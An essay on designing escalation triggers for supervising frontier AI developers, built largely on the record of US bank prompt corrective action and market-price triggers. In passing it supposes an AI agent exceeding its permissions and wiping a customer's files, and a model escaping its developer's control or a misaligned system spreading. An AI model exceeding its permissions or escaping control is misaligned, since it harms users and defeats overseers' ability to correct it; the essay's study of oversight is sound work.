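# Leading and lagging indicators as triggers for escalating restrictions on AI developers

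## What a trigger has to do: warning early enough to act

In the regulation of banks and other risky businesses, a trigger is a measurable condition that, once met, requires or permits a supervisor to act. The supervisor is a public body that continuously oversees a company and has the power to restrict it. A law creates an escalation ladder when it ties a series of triggers to fixed, increasingly severe restrictions. The United States has had such a ladder for banks since 1991, and some writers now want something similar for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a ladder prevents harm only if its triggers are met while there is still time to act, and the bank ladder relies on a measure that often changed too late.

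### The bank ladder and the proposals for AI

Congress created the bank ladder, prompt corrective action (PCA), after more than 2,900 insured banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its trigger is the capital ratio, which is a bank's own funds divided by its assets. Those funds absorb losses before depositors do. *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists five categories: well capitalized, adequately capitalized, undercapitalized, significantly undercapitalized and critically undercapitalized. A bank is undercapitalized if it misses the minimum on any of three versions of the ratio. In 2006 the minimum on the broadest version was 8% of assets weighted by risk, though supervisors have since tightened the rules. A bank below 8% had to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Below 6% it counted as significantly undercapitalized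 and faced harsher orders. Once its tangible equity fell to 2% of assets, the supervisor generally had to close it within 90 days.

The ladder constrains the supervisor as well as the bank. The U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* (PCA) section defines its purpose as resolving banks' problems at "the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund", which repays depositors when a bank fails. Before 1991, supervisors could let a weak bank carry on in the hope that it would recover, a practice called forbearance. Congress restricted this practice, as the chair of the FDIC, which runs the fund, recounts in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*. The results were mixed at best, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) concluded that PCA had not prevented widespread losses to the fund after 2007.

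One reason to copy bank regulation is that finding a danger does not oblige anyone to act on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes a scheme modelled on Basel III, the international bank-capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. The scheme would automatically impose tighter network isolation, more independent audits and slower deployment on a model that combines large training compute with much autonomy and wide reach, or that behaves unreliably under pressure.

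Wills instead argues, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, that because many of the worst AI risks are still speculative, a government could gather information now, hold off on rigid rules, and move from informal guidance to delayed deployments or revoked licences if serious risks appear. The small number of companies also makes close oversight affordable. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six US developers at the frontier, compared with eight bank holding companies under the fullest form of Federal Reserve supervision.

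These proposals resemble PCA but depart from its central feature, the limit on supervisors' discretion. Congress created PCA because it no longer trusted supervisors to judge when to escalate restrictions, whereas Wills leaves that judgement to the supervisor. Mehta lies in between, with numerical buffers that adjust automatically and a public body that keeps some discretion over their size. There is also disagreement about who should supervise. Thomas (2026) proposes an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the one that polices US securities brokers, and reports that Google and the head of Google DeepMind have since backed similar designs.

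### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm that a supervisor wants to prevent. A lagging indicator changes only once the harm, or the damage that makes it hard to avoid, has occurred. Both terms come from economics, where some statistics turn before the economy as a whole does. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) points out that economists broadly agree on what a turning point is, while safety engineers disagree about whether it is an accident, the weakening of a safety barrier, or a change in how the organisation works.

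So calling an indicator "leading" or "lagging" means little until the harm is specified. A bank's capital ratio lags the bad loans that reduce it, but slightly leads the cost to the insurance fund when the bank closes.

The chemical industry has argued for years about which safety indicators are leading and which are lagging. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) examines the report of the Baker inquiry, which followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, and a British government guide on safety measures. Managers of a plant can track the share of alarm tests done on schedule, the share of alarms that fail when tested, and the number that fail in actual use. Failures in testing are a leading indicator by the British guide's formal definition, but a lagging one by its distinction between inputs and outcomes, because a failed test shows that the plant has already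 been running with a faulty alarm. Hopkins concludes that the distinction between leading and lagging hardly matters for judging how well a company manages safety. It does matter for a trigger, because a supervisor has to act before harm occurs, but the indicator has to be described as leading with respect to a specific harm.

A single measure can therefore be both leading and lagging. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks on its own) exceeds its permissions and wipes a customer's files. A count of such incidents lags the loss of those files, but it may lead a much larger loss if a more capable successor has the same fault and works inside a hospital network. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* rejects this usage because a near miss, an event that could have caused severe harm but did not, is already the unwanted outcome of a failed barrier. A near miss does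 show that a barrier failed, but it can still come before a disaster and warn of it.

The evidence that small events warn of large ones is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Hopkins cites research in which virtually every major accident had warning signs beforehand, but research that starts from accidents cannot show how often the same signs appear without an accident following. The familiar pyramid, with many minor events at its base and a few disasters at its top, came from studies of ordinary workplace injuries. Mazri notes that nobody has shown the same linear relationship for explosions and toxic releases.

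Hopkins explains that catastrophes at any one industrial site are too rare to yield a meaningful rate, so managers have to count more frequent precursors. This reasoning applies even more strongly to catastrophic harm from AI, so supervisors of AI developers cannot wait for better data on disasters. They will have to rely on precursors whose connection to the harm is partly theoretical.

### Usable lead time

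Lead time is the time between a change in an indicator and the harm. A supervisor never gets all of it. The company has to report the change, the supervisor has to decide what to do, and the restriction has to take hold. Usable lead time is what remains:

$$U = (t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{signal}}) - d_{\text{report}} - d_{\text{decide}} - d_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the date of the harm and $t_{\text{signal}}$ is the date on which the indicator moves. The three delays are for reporting, deciding, and the restriction taking effect. If $U$ is zero or negative, the restriction takes effect too late, however early the indicator moved. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots, proposes tracking two of these delays: reporting latency and institutional response time.

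Delays can use up a long lead, as in this invented case. On day 0 a developer's model passes a danger mark on a test of hacking skill. On day 120 criminals use the model to shut down a power company. The developer reports its test scores quarterly, and this score reaches the supervisor on day 60. The supervisor's staff repeat the test, hear the developer's objections and issue an order on day 95. The developer then needs 30 days to check its customers' identities and move them to a restricted version, so it finishes on day 125, five days after the attack.

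Now suppose the same developer's monitoring system detects a sharp rise in attempts to misuse the model only 40 days before the attack. The company alerts the supervisor within a day. Under a rule agreed beforehand, the supervisor can order a temporary freeze on hacking-related functions within four days, and the freeze takes five days to work.

| Days | Hacking test score | Misuse alert |
|---|---:|---:|
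| Lead time | 120 | 40 |
| Reporting delay | 60 | 1 |
| Decision delay | 35 | 4 |
| Time for the restriction to work | 30 | 5 |
| Usable lead time | −5 | 30 |

The indicator with a third of the lead is the only useful one here, entirely because of the procedure around it. The test score could be made useful in the same way. Monthly reporting that delivered it by day 20 would add 40 days, moving it from −5 days to 35. PCA shortens a different delay by applying certain restrictions automatically, with no separate order, when a bank becomes undercapitalized. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that how often a supervisor should look depends on how fast things can go wrong. Banks file their main financial reports every quarter, and Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters, so a quarterly report on an AI developer could miss most of a cycle.

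Some developers already build this kind of margin into their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below the capability level that worries it. The threshold is meant to flag a model that may reach that level before the next round of testing, so it has to allow for how much a model can improve between rounds. A supervisor relying on it would need a further margin for the delays in the formula.

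The formula depends on the date of the harm, which nobody knows in advance. If the restriction works, the harm never happens and nobody learns what the lead time was. A supervisor therefore has only a range of possible lead times, and an average can hide how often the usable time is positive, which is what matters. Suppose the test score leads the attack by 60 days in half of cases and by 180 days in the other half. The average lead time is still 120 days and the average usable time is still −5 days, but the restriction takes effect 65 days after the attack in the first half of cases and 55 days before it in the second.

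### Harm that cannot be undone

For some harms, the formula should use the last date on which anyone could have prevented the harm, rather than the date on which people get hurt. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, are a clear example. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, and no order to the developer will retrieve the copies. If a terrorist uses such a model in an attack a year after publication, an indicator that moves in the second month comes ten months before the attack but too late to keep the weights private. A supervisor could still warn likely targets or help them defend themselves, but could no longer block publication, which would have worked best.

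A developer that keeps its weights and sells access over the internet can still correct a mistake by limiting what the model does, restricting who uses it or withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a framework for doing so when a catastrophic risk emerges after release. Even then, the last delay in the formula can be long because customers come to depend on new capabilities, as a summary of the paper published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute acknowledges. A restriction that takes an afternoon in the first week may take months once other businesses have built products on the model. Withholding release does not remove the problem either, since a model used inside the company could escape its control or be stolen before any customer sees it.

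Acting late is easier to recover from in banking. When a supervisor closes a bank too late, the insurance fund pays more, and in a wider panic the central bank can lend. Mehta observes that no equivalent instrument exists once a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, has spread. Waiting for proof is therefore riskier with AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that firm evidence about AI risks may become available only after intervention has become costlier or less effective, and recommends that regulators be ready to act before harm has fully materialised. This is a reason to set triggers early, but an early signal that has little to do with the harm still gives a supervisor no basis for acting.

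### Four tests for any trigger

Four questions apply to every candidate trigger: how early it moves, how reliably it separates dangerous cases from safe ones, whether an outsider can measure it, and whether the supervised company can manipulate it.

A trigger is early enough if it leaves time to act before a named harm, after subtracting any delays. Good candidates for such triggers are scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the field lacks real-time indicators that would warn of rapid capability gains. It suggests building some, such as the share of AI research tasks that AI agents can complete.

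A reliable trigger avoids both missed alarms, when it fails to fire before a harm, and false alarms, when it fires although no harm was coming. Even a precise measure can fail badly if it tracks the wrong danger. Hopkins recalls that the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent record on injuries that kept staff off work but managed its major hazards poorly, and it later exploded. Counting slips and falls does not measure the risk of an explosion, and a drop in rude chatbot replies might be equally uninformative about whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

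Outsiders usually have to measure a substitute for what they care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Bank capital appears in accounts that have to balance, but Mehta concedes that AI capability has no equivalent to audit, so a supervisor may need access to the model itself, or staff who can repeat the company's tests.

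People are more likely to manipulate a measure once it carries consequences. Banks have chosen favourable assumptions in their internal models to make their assets look less risky, and the Basel rules now stop banks from using those models to bring risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI developer could similarly spend its required testing hours where it expects to find nothing. Mehta's scheme would count expert testing hours but give more weight to independent testers with deep access to the model, and he suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier testing.

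These demands conflict. A fixed, published trigger shortens the decision delay because everyone knows beforehand what will follow when a company crosses the line. It also lets the company arrange to stop just short of that line. Letting the supervisor judge each case makes this harder, but it slows the decision and allows the forbearance that PCA was supposed to end. Mehta proposes that measures averaged over recent weeks or months set the ordinary level of restriction, and that a single dangerous test result can tighten it at once. This protects against a company that improves its numbers for one reporting date, though not against one that can influence the test result.

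## Why bank capital ratios gave too little warning

A capital ratio is an attractive trigger because it applies to banks of every size and directly measures their cushion against losses. But it can give warning too late, because capital falls only when a bank books a loss, which may be long after the loan has gone bad. Auditors reported this lag to Congress before Congress built prompt corrective action (PCA) around capital, and the bank failures of 2008 to 2010 and of 2023 showed the harm it could do.

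### The warning of 1991

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (April 1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards on 1 January 1988. The auditors chose the banks at random from three locations, 24 for each of the three federal bank supervisors, and read what examiners had written about them earlier. At least a year before January 1988, examiners had found serious problems with assets at 61% of the banks, earnings at 71% and management at 47%.

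Usually, weak managers adopted poor lending policies, borrowers defaulted, earnings suffered, and after a period of poor earnings the bank's capital fell. GAO therefore called capital a valid but lagging indicator. However, GAO started with banks that were already short of capital and looked backwards, so it could show that other problems usually came first, but not how many banks had the same problems and never ran short of capital.

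Supervisors had often seen the trouble and waited. GAO thought they should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases. Some feared that a public order would scare off the investors a weak bank needed, and did not want to act until capital fell below the minimum. Supervisors had taken the strongest action available against 15 of the 22 banks that rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem, but against only 6 of the 20 that did neither. The stronger action may not explain the difference, because supervisors may have pressed hardest where they thought a bank could still be saved.

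GAO proposed a series of "tripwires" triggered first by weak internal controls, then by problems with loans, earnings, management or cash, and only at the third step by capital. Congress tied PCA's mandatory restrictions to capital alone. A companion provision, section 39, required supervisors to set standards for other aspects of a bank, at first with numerical limits for asset quality and earnings. Congress dropped the requirement for numerical limits in 1994, and GAO later judged that section 39 left supervisors with about as much discretion as they had before 1991.

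### What happened when banks crossed the line

PCA faced no serious test until 2007, because few banks failed before then. More than 300 then failed in four years, and the insurance fund fell from $52.8 billion in early 2008 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009. For its 2011 study, GAO followed every bank that fell below the minimum capital ratios between January 2006 and September 2010.

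Of the 569 banks, 270 had failed by the end of the period, every one at a loss to the fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved, many through mergers, at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30, about one in twenty, were open and neither undercapitalized nor on the list.

Another 25 banks failed without first registering as undercapitalized, so their capital ratios had given no warning. Their median cost to the fund was 29.1% of assets, compared with 27.7% for the banks that had gone through PCA. After adjusting for the quality of the banks' assets and the size of their deposits, GAO estimated that PCA had saved 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

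The mandatory steps also came very late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less before they failed. Of the 270 failed banks that entered PCA, 69 were already significantly undercapitalized when they first crossed a threshold and 39 were critically undercapitalized, so two in five skipped at least the first step of restrictions that were supposed to tighten gradually. Supervisors told GAO that PCA was never meant for such a steep decline.

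The inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011). Over a slightly different period, they counted 489 undercapitalized banks, of which 291 failed. They concluded that supervisors had generally followed the law as written, but that few options remained by the time its mandatory provisions applied. Preliminary figures suggested that losses were a larger share of assets than in the crisis that had prompted Congress to create PCA, although FDIC officials thought it too early to compare.

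### How far capital trailed bad loans

GAO's quarterly figures show the lag. In the table, bad (nonperforming) loans are those in arrears or on which the bank has stopped counting interest as income, plus property it has taken over from borrowers. All figures are percentages of assets.

| Quarter | Capital at banks that later failed | Bad loans at banks that later failed | Bad loans at healthy peers |
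|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2006 | 11.08 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Q1 2007 | 11.38 | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Q4 2007 | 10.09 | 3.18 | 1.00 |
| Q4 2008 | 6.89 | 8.66 | 2.19 |
| Q2 2009 | 5.61 | 11.28 | 2.98 |

By the end of 2007, bad loans at the banks that later failed had more than quadrupled and stood at three times the level at their peers, while capital had fallen by less than a tenth. Even in mid-2009, the group's leverage ratio, one of the three ratios that PCA uses, was 4.33%, just above the 4% minimum, though the weakest banks had already fallen below it.

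To measure how much warning each ratio gave, GAO matched every failed bank with two healthy ones from the same state. It then estimated a logistic regression, which relates the odds of failure to a weighted sum of a bank's characteristics:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the bank fails within the next year. The $x$ terms are measures such as capital, earnings, bad loans and securities the bank could sell quickly, and each $\beta$ is the weight that best fits the data. A bank with average values had a 2.8% chance of failing. If its bad loans were one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average, the chance rose to 7.8%. For an otherwise average bank that lent heavily to a few sectors of the economy, the chance was 3.7%. The auditors allowed an extra quarter for banks' reports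 to arrive, so the test already includes a reporting delay.

The auditors tested the model on the same banks they had used to fit it, which makes any model look more accurate than it is. However, they had taken most of the measures from research on the previous wave of failures, so the choice of measures was tested on new data. The 2.8% figure also comes from a sample with unusually many failures, so it does not show how often banks fail in general.

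In this test, capital predicted failure well over one year. A one-standard-deviation increase in capital lowered the predicted chance of failure within a year by 2.7 percentage points, almost to zero. When GAO extended the forecast to two years, the weight on capital shrank from about −36 to −8, while the weight on bad loans grew from 28 to 42. Weights from separate regressions are only roughly comparable, but the pattern fits the sequence the auditors had described in 1991.

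PCA's thresholds were a second fault, besides its choice of measure. Capital could help predict failure a year ahead, but the thresholds were so low that many banks crossed them only in their last months. Higher thresholds would have triggered action earlier, but with more false alarms. GAO surveyed 29 specialists, about half of them supervisors, and 17 thought that higher thresholds would make PCA more effective. More of them, 26 of the 28 who answered, supported a trigger based on asset quality.

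### Earlier signals that obliged nobody to act

Supervisors already had better warnings than capital. Between inspections, their staff used banks' quarterly reports to put doubtful cases on a watch or review list. Examiners also rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and gave it an overall, or composite, rating on the same scale. A composite of 3 or worse meant that the bank was in unsatisfactory condition. Looking back from the date of failure, GAO found these lead times:

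| Event | Time before failure | Failed banks reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Placed on a watch or review list | Median 631 days | 252, of which 82.5% had been listed |
| Composite rating of 3 | Median 508 days | 292, of which at most 35% received it |
| Rating of 3 in any single area | Median 459 days | 292, of which 76% received it |
| First enforcement action outside PCA | 180 days or less at half | 60 that failed from January 2008 to June 2009 |
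| Undercapitalized | Two quarters or less at nearly half | 270 |

The medians cover different sets of banks, so comparing them can be misleading. The median lead is shorter for a rating of 3 in one area than for a composite 3, even though a bank should receive the first no later than the second. This is because 65% of the failed banks jumped past a composite 3 in a single quarter, typically from 2 to 4. The 508-day median therefore covers only the minority that declined slowly enough to receive a composite 3. The rest would not have triggered a ladder with a step at 3 until they reached 4 or 5.

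These figures also don't show how often the early signals gave false alarms. The FDIC's list of problem banks, those with a composite rating of 4 or 5, had grown to 860 by September 2010, and most banks on such lists survive. The inspectors general found that 61% of the problem banks in the period they studied never became undercapitalized. Some of those banks may have recovered because a supervisor stepped in, which would make the alarm a success, but the data can't distinguish these cases from false alarms.

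### Where the time went

The formula for usable lead time helps to locate the delay. A watch list is the supervisor's own product, so by the time a bank appears on it the reporting delay is already over. If a typical bank went on the list 631 days before failure and faced its first enforcement action 180 days before, the supervisor spent the difference deciding:

$$d_{\text{decide}} = 631 - 180 = 451 \text{ days}$$

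$$U = 631 - 0 - 451 - d_{\text{effect}} = 180 - d_{\text{effect}}$$

A bank that needed more than 180 days to raise capital, sell assets or find a buyer had no usable lead time left, even though the warning came almost two years ahead. The same subtraction for the composite rating of 3 gives a decision delay of 328 days.

This estimate is rough because the two medians, 631 and 180, come from different samples, and the difference between them may not equal the median delay in any group of banks. The 60 banks may also overrepresent cases in which supervision went badly, because they come from the reviews of failures that inspectors general must carry out when a bank causes a large loss to the fund.

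Individual bank histories avoid the first problem. GAO reconstructed the timelines of eight banks, chosen for variety and too few to generalise from. For three of the banks that failed, exact dates are available for both events, and the first enforcement action came 238, 381 and 547 days after the bank went on a watch list. The bank with the longest gap was listed at the end of 2007, received its first enforcement action on 30 June 2009 and became undercapitalized three months later. The bank with the 381-day gap failed without ever entering PCA.

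Supervisors acted sooner as the crisis went on. Of the 60 early failures, 28% faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days, compared with about 8% of the later failures that GAO reviewed. The share with no action until the last 180 days fell from 50% to 22%. Supervisors may have learned from the first failures, but banks that failed later had also spent more of the crisis under scrutiny. The Federal Reserve denied that its enforcement had been inconsistent, and the auditors replied that they had found cases of late action at every agency.

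Besides slow procedure, supervisors were delayed by the difficulty of restraining a bank while its risky business was still making money, as they had been in the 1980s. Of the undercapitalized banks that the inspectors general sampled, 86% were under formal enforcement actions. Supervisors had usually imposed these before capital fell below the minimum, but after the banks' finances had begun to decline.

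Prompt corrective action had largely removed the delay in deciding to act, but only in response to capital ratios, which gave warning in the last months before a bank failed. Watch lists and ratings gave warning a year or two ahead, but supervisors had no deadline for responding to them. An escalation ladder for AI developers would have the same defect if it used early measures, such as test scores, only to inform the supervisor and triggered mandatory restrictions after a later event, such as a serious incident.

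### Two banks that failed with strong capital

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed two days apart in March 2023, though neither had come near the capital trigger. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent company ended 2022 with a common equity ratio of 12%, above the average for similar companies, and Signature's was 10%. The ratio compares the highest-quality capital with assets weighted by risk. Later that March, the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, including $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank.

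Both banks had grown very fast and relied heavily on deposits above the insured limit of $250,000, which depositors have the most reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank had also bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. Most of those losses stayed out of its capital ratio as long as it did not sell the securities. Losses were therefore booked late again, this time on securities instead of loans. The delay was far more dangerous here because depositors can empty a bank in days, while bad loans take months or years to use up its capital.

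Three of the four supervisors had already told GAO in 2011 that banks with a sudden shortage of cash often failed early in the crisis without ever triggering PCA. A capital ratio measures whether a bank can absorb losses, but it is a poor guide to whether the bank can meet many withdrawals at once.

Supervisors again saw trouble years before the banks failed, when examiners criticised how Silicon Valley Bank and Signature managed the risk of a run. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finalised it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC issued an enforcement action against Signature the day before it failed. GAO attributed the Federal Reserve's delay partly to vague procedures, under which examiners had to weigh the number and importance of a bank's unresolved problems but had no set number at which to escalate.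 Federal Reserve officials replied that examiners needed discretion to fit their response to each bank.

### The case for keeping capital as the only trigger

PCA's defenders largely accept the criticism of its timing. In a reply that GAO reprinted, the Federal Reserve agreed with the 2011 study that the capital triggers were not timely and that PCA did not prevent costs to the fund. Both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC wanted to keep PCA, which the FDIC described as a backstop to its other powers.

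Prompt corrective action (PCA) gives supervisors an orderly way to close a bank. Its 90-day closure rule gives the FDIC time to let buyers inspect the bank's books, which FDIC staff told GAO brings higher bids. PCA also helps state supervisors resist the heavy pressure they often face to keep a local bank open. The inspectors general credited PCA with limiting forbearance and with stopping banks from taking large risks to restore their capital.

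PCA's other main benefit is that it encourages banks to maintain enough capital to avoid its triggers. FDIC officials said that banks often hold more capital than PCA requires for this reason, and 27 of the 28 specialists who answered GAO's question agreed that the law gives banks a reason to avoid or repair a shortage. The comparison of losses at failed banks cannot detect this effect, because both groups were subject to the same law and neither includes banks that survived because they held extra capital. The FDIC also said that nobody can know how large the losses would have been without PCA in the worst crisis since the Great Depression. That is fair, but it leaves the size of the benefit unknown and does not address the complaint that the restrictions came too late for the banks that did fail.

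The agencies have resisted adding other triggers for more than thirty years. In 1991 they doubted that anyone could quantify factors such as management quality, and they wanted to keep their discretion. During the 1990s they tried to make a bank's capital requirement reflect how concentrated its lending was, but could not find a reliable enough measure. In 2011 the FDIC argued that capital, unlike the alternatives, applies to every kind of bank, and warned that new triggers might have unintended effects on the industry. GAO replied that the basis for expecting greater risks from new triggers was unclear.

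After the 2011 study, the agencies set up a working group, which decided not to ask Congress for triggers based on anything other than capital. Federal Reserve officials later admitted to GAO that they had not carefully considered the advantages and disadvantages of such triggers. FDIC officials saw some merit in the idea and thought it would cost little, but they worried that the public might interpret explicit triggers as restrictions on lending, and that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

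The last objection has some merit. Bad loans were an excellent warning before 2008, but a trigger based on them might well have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose losses came from securities. This is a reason to use several measures, but hardly a reason to rely on capital ratios, which missed it too.

Two existing laws could have supplied such measures without any change to PCA. After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large bank holding companies, based on forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finalised it. Regulators have rarely used the other law, Section 39. FDIC officials told GAO that they had used it to escalate a case only three times since January 2018, and Federal Reserve officials had not used it for that purpose.

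The FDIC changed its procedures in August 2023. Its examiners must now consider an enforcement action when a serious problem remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and must justify in writing any decision not to escalate. Under that rule, they would have had to consider action against Signature as early as 2019. The rule did not require them to act, although officials said in the 2024 review that they planned to make escalation the expected course.

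In 2024 GAO recommended that Congress consider adding triggers that respond to unsafe practices before capital falls, and that the Federal Reserve write measurable criteria for escalation. GAO still lists both recommendations as open. Congress had taken no action by February 2026, and Federal Reserve staff said on 7 August 2026 that they were still evaluating their procedures.

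## Market prices as triggers for early intervention

A bank's capital ratio falls only when the bank books a loss, but investors can sell its shares and bonds as soon as they suspect one. Some economists have therefore proposed adding market prices to the triggers in prompt corrective action (PCA). The usual candidates are share prices, yields on subordinated debt and the prices of credit default swaps. Subordinated debt consists of bonds whose holders are repaid only after depositors and other creditors. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price rises as default looks more likely.

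### Why prices might move first

The case for these triggers begins with the fact that a bank's financial statements can miss losses. *Sub-Debt Yield Spreads as Bank Risk Measures* (Evanoff and Wall, 2001) explains that accounting rules kept the effect of higher interest rates out of the reported value of assets that a bank meant to hold to maturity. Losses of this kind helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Investors have a reason to look past the reported figures because they stand to lose their own money.

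Evanoff and Wall prefer subordinated debt to shares as a trigger for intervention. Holders of this debt lose money soon after shareholders do and gain little if a risky strategy succeeds, so their interests are close to the supervisor's. Shareholders do gain when such a strategy succeeds, so a bank's share price can rise while the bank is becoming more dangerous.

A price can also respond to any kind of trouble. Some banks failed in the 1980s because they had bet on high energy prices, and others got into difficulty a few years later through commercial property. A trigger designed around one of these episodes could miss the next, and the FDIC had this worry about triggers other than capital.

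Prices carry this information only if investors expect to bear the losses. After the government rescued every creditor of Continental Illinois, a large bank, in 1984, investors had reason to think that the biggest banks' bonds were safe whatever the banks did. Evidence that riskier banks paid higher yields is mixed for the early and mid-1980s and clearer for the period after the FDIC began imposing losses on bondholders. Prices are also hard to use as triggers because only the largest banks have traded securities, and the parent company usually issues them, whereas PCA applies to the bank.

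### Tests against supervisors and capital ratios

In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) compared supervisors' confidential assessments of large US bank holding companies with investors' judgement, using data from 1989 to 1992, when many banks failed. Share and bond prices generally predicted later changes in a company's performance better than supervisors' assessments did, unless the assessment was based on a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors' information therefore seems to have been good when they collected it but to have gone out of date between visits, which is when a daily price would be most useful.

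Evanoff and Wall ran a more direct test of the proposed trigger. They asked whether capital ratios or subordinated-debt spreads better predicted the rating that examiners would give a bank or its parent. A spread is the extra yield that investors demand over a government bond of similar maturity. One version of the test put both measures into the same equation:

$$\text{rating}_t = a + g_c\,\text{capital}_{t-1} + g_y\,\text{spread}_{t-1} + e_t$$

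Here $t-1$ is the end of the quarter before examiners assigned the rating, the two $g$ terms are the weights that best fit the data, and $e_t$ is the prediction error. Some capital ratios, including the summary measure that triggers PCA, had almost no predictive power. Spreads predicted ratings slightly better than the best capital ratio did, but the difference was not statistically significant and the prediction errors were fairly large.

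This supports spreads as a supplement to capital, but it doesn't show that they give much earlier warning, because the test covered a forecast horizon of no more than about a quarter. The test also treats the examiners' rating as correct, so if examiners were slow to downgrade a weak bank, a spread that had correctly widened would count as a mistake. Over longer periods, the share and bond prices of bank holding companies have moved as much as a year before supervisors changed a rating. However, adding those prices to forecasts based on supervisors' own data improved the forecasts by no more than chance could explain.

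The 2008 financial crisis is the strongest reason to doubt that market prices can reliably trigger early intervention. Min (2015) observes in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* that bank regulation had relied heavily on creditors to restrain risky banks since the late 1980s, but creditors did not prevent risk from building up before the crisis. Prices may react quickly when investors change their minds, but they can understate risk for years if investors misjudge it.

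### What Silicon Valley Bank's shares showed

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates both points. Shares in its parent company rose from about $388 at the end of 2020 to about $678 at the end of 2021, while the bank was taking the risks that later caused it to fail. During 2022 the shares fell by about two thirds, to about $230, although the parent's capital ratio was still above average.

Much of that fall came before the bank's failure in March 2023, so a supervisor watching the shares would have had months of warning. But the warning would have been hard to interpret, because the bank's customers were mostly young technology companies and technology shares were falling everywhere. Examiners had also begun criticizing the bank years earlier, while its shares were still rising. Federal Financial Analytics, a consulting firm, argues that regulators mistook the market's confidence for a sign that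 the bank was resilient, which suggests that a high share price can delay intervention.

Karen Petrou (2023) has proposed adding share prices to prompt corrective action (PCA). A bank whose shares fell towards or below book value, the value of its equity in the accounts, would face limits on dividends and a check of its plan for an orderly closure. If short selling, in which traders bet that a share will fall, surged, supervisors would have to examine the traders' reasons. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent was still trading a little above book value, so a share-price trigger set at book value might not have fired until very late.

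### When the price anticipates the rescue

Using a price as a trigger can change the price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a supervisor who uses the price of a bank's securities to decide whether the bank needs help. Investors pay more for the securities because they know the supervisor may help.

Suppose that a supervisor's intervention would add 15 to the value of any bank, but is costly enough to be worthwhile only for banks worth less than 100. For simplicity, let the price be that of the whole bank. If investors know a bank's value $\theta$ and expect the supervisor to choose correctly, the price is:

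$$P(\theta) = \begin{cases}\theta + 15 & \text{if } \theta < 100\\ \theta & \text{if } \theta \ge 100\end{cases}$$

| Value without help | Should the supervisor act? | Market price |
|---:|---|---:|
| 80 | Yes | 95 |
| 90 | Yes | 105 |
| 99 | Yes | 114 |
| 105 | No | 105 |
| 114 | No | 114 |
| 120 | No | 120 |

A price of 105 could mean that a bank is worth 90 and investors expect the supervisor to rescue it, or that the bank is sound and worth 105. Every price from 100 up to 115 is ambiguous in the same way, and the banks priced in that range include the borderline cases, where the supervisor most needs help.

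The supervisor can resolve the ambiguity with its own information, if that is accurate enough. Suppose its examiners can estimate a bank's value to within 5. They will put the bank worth 90 between 85 and 95, and the bank worth 105 between 100 and 110, so they can tell the two apart. If their error can be as large as 10, an estimate of 97 could be for either bank. In general, the examiners' largest error has to be less than half the gain from intervention, or 7.5 here. Market prices therefore cannot replace inspections, even if investors together know the bank's condition perfectly, as Bond and colleagues assume.

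If the supervisor has no information of its own, no set of prices is consistent with what it will do. If two banks have the same price, the supervisor must treat them alike, but then they are worth different amounts and their prices should differ. If every bank has a different price, the supervisor can identify the weak ones and rescue them, which makes some prices equal again. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, because dealers would lose money by quoting a price.

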